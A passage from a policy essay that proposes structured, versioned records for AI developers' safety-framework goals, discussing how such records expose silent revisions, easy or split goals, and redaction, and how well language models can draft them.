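| Easy goal | Catches some that are impossible to fail | Helps after many goals | Needed |
| Redefined term | No help | Catches new wording | Needed for new interpretations |
| Splitting a goal | No help | Catches later splits | Needed for splits made at the start |
| Retiring a goal | Catches a missing grade | Catches a deleted goal | Needed to judge the reason |

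A schema can require a number wherever a goal implies one. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, so the schema could require the length of the list and the number that would count as success, say 30 out of 40. Readers could then see any additions to the list. The schema couldn't require a number for "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state. A field for what would count as a miss would help a little. The company might write "no meaningful progress", and an examiner could point out that this is too vague to be much of a test.

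The same field would expose some easy goals, such as the follow-up to Anthropic's data-retention report, which Anthropic could have missed only by saying nothing. Most easy goals are harder to spot from outside. Comparing a company's stated confidence with its results can help, but only after many goals. A company that is 90 percent confident of each goal should miss about one in ten. If the goals are independent, it would still meet all of its first five 59 percent of the time, so five successes would be very weak evidence that its goals are easier than it claims. Thirty in a row would be stronger evidence, because that would happen only 4 percent of the time. No developer is likely to have 30 closed goals soon, so for now someone has to find out how far along the work was when the company set each goal.

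A locked history helps most when a developer redefines a term. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, which originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader who has both versions can find the missing number in seconds.

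A developer's own summary of changes to its safety framework is a poor substitute for the full history. Zhu examined eight framework revisions for which the developer had published some explanation, such as a changelog or blog post, and found 392 material changes. The explanations gave no sign of 30 percent of these changes, and for another 34 percent they gave only the general kind of commitment that had changed. Together, these two groups included 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases, and only language models checked the classifications, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

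Someone other than the developer also has to keep that history. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not of its largest revision, version 3.0. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers can't check the framework's list of changes against them.

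A company can also reinterpret a goal without changing its wording. Anthropic graded the simulation project on its "substantive components", a distinction the goal didn't make, and an examiner would have to decide whether physical security counts as substantive. Anthropic's renaming of provable inference to "inference verification" is less troubling, because the company explained that the old name suggested a narrower approach than it needed. But a broader term can make a goal easier to meet, so the record should keep both names under one identifier.

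Splitting a goal into several can raise a company's reported success rate. Suppose Norland AI, the fictional developer from earlier, aims to protect its model weights from theft. It divides this goal into four simple tasks and one very hard one, finishes the simple ones and reports that it has met 80 percent of its goals. If Norland splits the goal after publishing it, the history shows one identifier turning into five. If it publishes five goals from the start, nothing in the record looks wrong. The choice of what to count can also change a percentage when nobody is trying to improve it. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict share of silent changes fell from 64 to 49 percent.

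Retiring a goal is the easiest of these tactics to address. A schema could require a grade for every goal whose target date has passed, including retired ones. Anthropic would then have had to grade its Constitution goal "met", "partly met" or "missed". If a company drops a goal before the deadline, a locked history would still show the goal, with no result. Outsiders will often need an examiner to tell them whether the company had a good reason for dropping it.

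A company could still enter a false result, as schedulers in Phoenix did with patients' dates. An examiner would need to see the underlying work to detect this.

### Can language models already do this?

Developers may not need to publish anything new if a language model can read a safety roadmap and fill in the record. This objection is serious and has become stronger as models have improved.

Company accounts allow a direct test of tagging, because researchers can give a model the same figures with and without tags. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) reports the full results of Farr and colleagues' study of 5,000 annual reports. The error rate was 18.24 percent with plain text, 15.75 percent with HTML and 9.19 percent with XBRL.

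Errors of scale fell from 8.16 percent with plain text to 0.11 percent with XBRL, according to the researchers' summary from XBRL US (2025). That drop accounts for about eight of the nine percentage points by which XBRL beat plain text. Safety goals rarely contain figures in thousands or millions, so tags would probably help a model less with a roadmap than with a balance sheet.

Models are also fairly good at turning prose into records. For *DarkMatterFM-Registry* (2026), GPT-5.5 extracted structured descriptions of dark-matter theories from physics papers. A Claude model checked the sections in a sample of 75 records against the papers and judged 81 to 84 percent of them fully correct. It found no invented content, and most of the other sections presumably needed only small repairs. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models' decisions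 about transcripts matched an expert standard 87 to 93 percent of the time.

Zhu's work is closer to this task. Two Claude models each coded 50 items from the safety frameworks. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material was 0.94 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all, and the models often differed from Zhu on whether an announcement was full or partial.

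Choosing a tag from a large taxonomy has been harder. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on matching figures with 17,688 accounting tags, and the best model chose correctly 19 percent of the time. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They also had to choose from 200 tags selected by a search program, which included the right one only about a third of the time. *Financial Numerical Entity Understanding* (Li, 2025) reports a score of 0.82 out of 1 for a smaller model trained for tagging. A taxonomy for safety goals might need only 100 tags, so current models would probably manage well.

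Small error rates add up across the 14 fields of the Phase 1 record. If a model gets each field right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole record right only 49 percent of the time. At 99 percent per field, the figure is 87 percent. But a person could check a dozen records in an afternoon, so these errors are a reason to review the model's work rather than do without it.

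The better reply to the objection is that the prose leaves out information the record needs. Even a perfect reader couldn't fill in four of the 14 fields, because Anthropic hasn't published its confidence, the goal's owner, the evidence or whether it redacted this goal. A developer that had to fill in the record would at least have to decide whether to provide this information.

Blank fields may also discourage models from guessing. *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?* (2026), a pilot by the consultancy Tesseract, asked a model questions about the narrative parts of company reports. The model declined to answer in seven of nine runs when it had only the tagged facts, but answered every time when it had the full document. For extracting figures, structured data gave almost no advantage over PDFs (40 correct answers out of 45, against 39) and used nearly three times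 as much text. The pilot covered three companies and one fairly small model, so these results are only suggestive.

### Few companies and no common standards

XBRL is useful partly because thousands of companies use the same tags. Only about a dozen frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, and a researcher can read all of the current ones in a few days, so shared tags would add little for comparing companies.

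Following changes over time takes much more work. Zhu's collection contains 43 framework files from twelve developers, and tracing twelve revisions meant coding 710 rows of commitments. Identifiers and version histories would therefore be more useful at first than shared tags, and a developer could introduce them without consulting anyone. If the companies later want common tags, twelve of them should be able to agree more easily than thousands could.

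They would still have no equivalent of accounting standards to start from. Developers could use the same tag for a "High" level of risk but define it differently, so the common fields should stick to facts such as dates, status and who graded the result. Each record could link to the developer's own definitions of its thresholds.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to conflicting test results in a shared database. The model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge test with one testing program and 48.8 with another. The database keeps both scores, along with how testers obtained them. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy of developers' decisions would also record differences without a judgment on which is better. Readers would get an accurate list but would have to rank the differences themselves.

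Fixed fields could also keep a bad measure in use. If a regulator's form had a box for a particular biology test, developers might go on reporting it long after every new model got nearly full marks. The record avoids this by giving each goal its own indicator, which stays fixed only until that goal closes. New versions of the schema can also add fields without rewriting old records, as Batzner and colleagues do.

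However, the database accepts incomplete records, because many published results come with little information. Averaged across its 31 source formats, only 23 percent of records include the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and only 27 percent identify the service that ran the model. A safety schema would need a few required fields, with everything else optional.

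### Redaction and cost

Redaction is harder to address because the facts that would show whether a security goal succeeded are often the ones an attacker would want. A record can mark where information is missing, but it can't replace that information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies can usually handle such risks by publishing high-level information, redacting reports or giving auditors secure access. That seems reasonable for Phase 1. Anthropic could publish the number of controls in its inventory and let an examiner read the list.

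Security is sometimes a weaker reason for withholding information than it sounds. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators, found that eight of 13 companies had described how they protect their model weights. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

A company could also prove that it hadn't rewritten a secret goal. Norland could publish a hash of the full text on the day it sets the goal, then show the text to an auditor a year later. If the text still produces the same hash, the wording hasn't changed. Norland would need to add some random characters before computing the hash, because outsiders could otherwise guess a short text and check it against the published hash. The auditor would still have to find out whether Norland had done the work.

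Keeping the records current seems to need little staff time. Judging by Anthropic's log, its records would need about two updates a month, while far smaller companies tag hundreds of figures in every set of accounts. Lawyers' time may be more expensive, but temporary protection from liability for honest mistakes, like the SEC's in the first years of XBRL, would ease their worry about precise entries. That protection should end once companies have had some practice.

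### Three ways to start

Outsiders could begin tagging public documents now. Zhu has already released the framework files, their hashes and the coding. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system that searches developers' documents and asks three language models whether each topic is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The system takes the majority answer and fills in a standard form. Majority voting usually corrects a random error by one model, but all three may misread the same ambiguous sentence.

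The Foundation Model Transparency Index tested a similar system on six companies using Claude 4, which is now an old model. The system missed an average of eight pieces of information per company that the researchers had found. It also found 13 that they hadn't, though some were probably irrelevant. The researchers used their own judgement for the published scores.

Developers can ignore records that outsiders make, as federal agencies ignored the files that StratML's volunteers made for them. Outsiders also can't fill in the four fields that Anthropic left unanswered. But they may have some influence. Some companies disclosed more about how they protect model weights because the index team asked.

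A voluntary schema would let developers supply the missing facts. Batzner and colleagues show that a common format can spread quickly when joining is easy. They took structured feedback from about 40 researchers, wrote programs that convert existing test logs to the format, and by May 2026 had collected more than 200,000 results on over 22,000 models. Volunteers can gather test results from public leaderboards and papers, but only Norland knows who owns its goals. Batzner and colleagues expect that AI labs may continue to omit important details. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), most formats for reporting AI tests remain proposals because nobody builds the tools and websites people need to use them.

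Developers also have little reason to voluntarily adopt a format that makes missed goals easier to find. Anthropic might be an exception, since it already publishes most of the content and wants other companies to publish their own goals. If it went first, its competitors could wait to see whether the press used the data mainly to embarrass it.

A regulator could require everyone to take part, but a template does little without enforcement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this criticism of AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The law has no clear path to enforcement, and penalties under the state's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation. Federal agencies have neglected machine-readable plans, which suggests that AI developers could neglect a template too.

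The template would also have to record material changes to a commitment. Zhu found that 60 percent of material changes were silent in the three revisions completed before California's SB 53 took effect, and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but the justification it requires for a material change needn't list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. In the Phase 1 record, this would add one field to each revision.

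The most promising start would combine the first and third routes. Outsiders could use a language model to draft records for all twelve developers, check the drafts by hand and send them to the companies for correction. Disputes over the drafts would show which fields people understand and which need better definitions. A regulator could then require the fields that had worked. New York's new AI office is a natural candidate because it has rulemaking authority, and it could begin with the identifier, the exact wording, the target date, the status and the grader's name.
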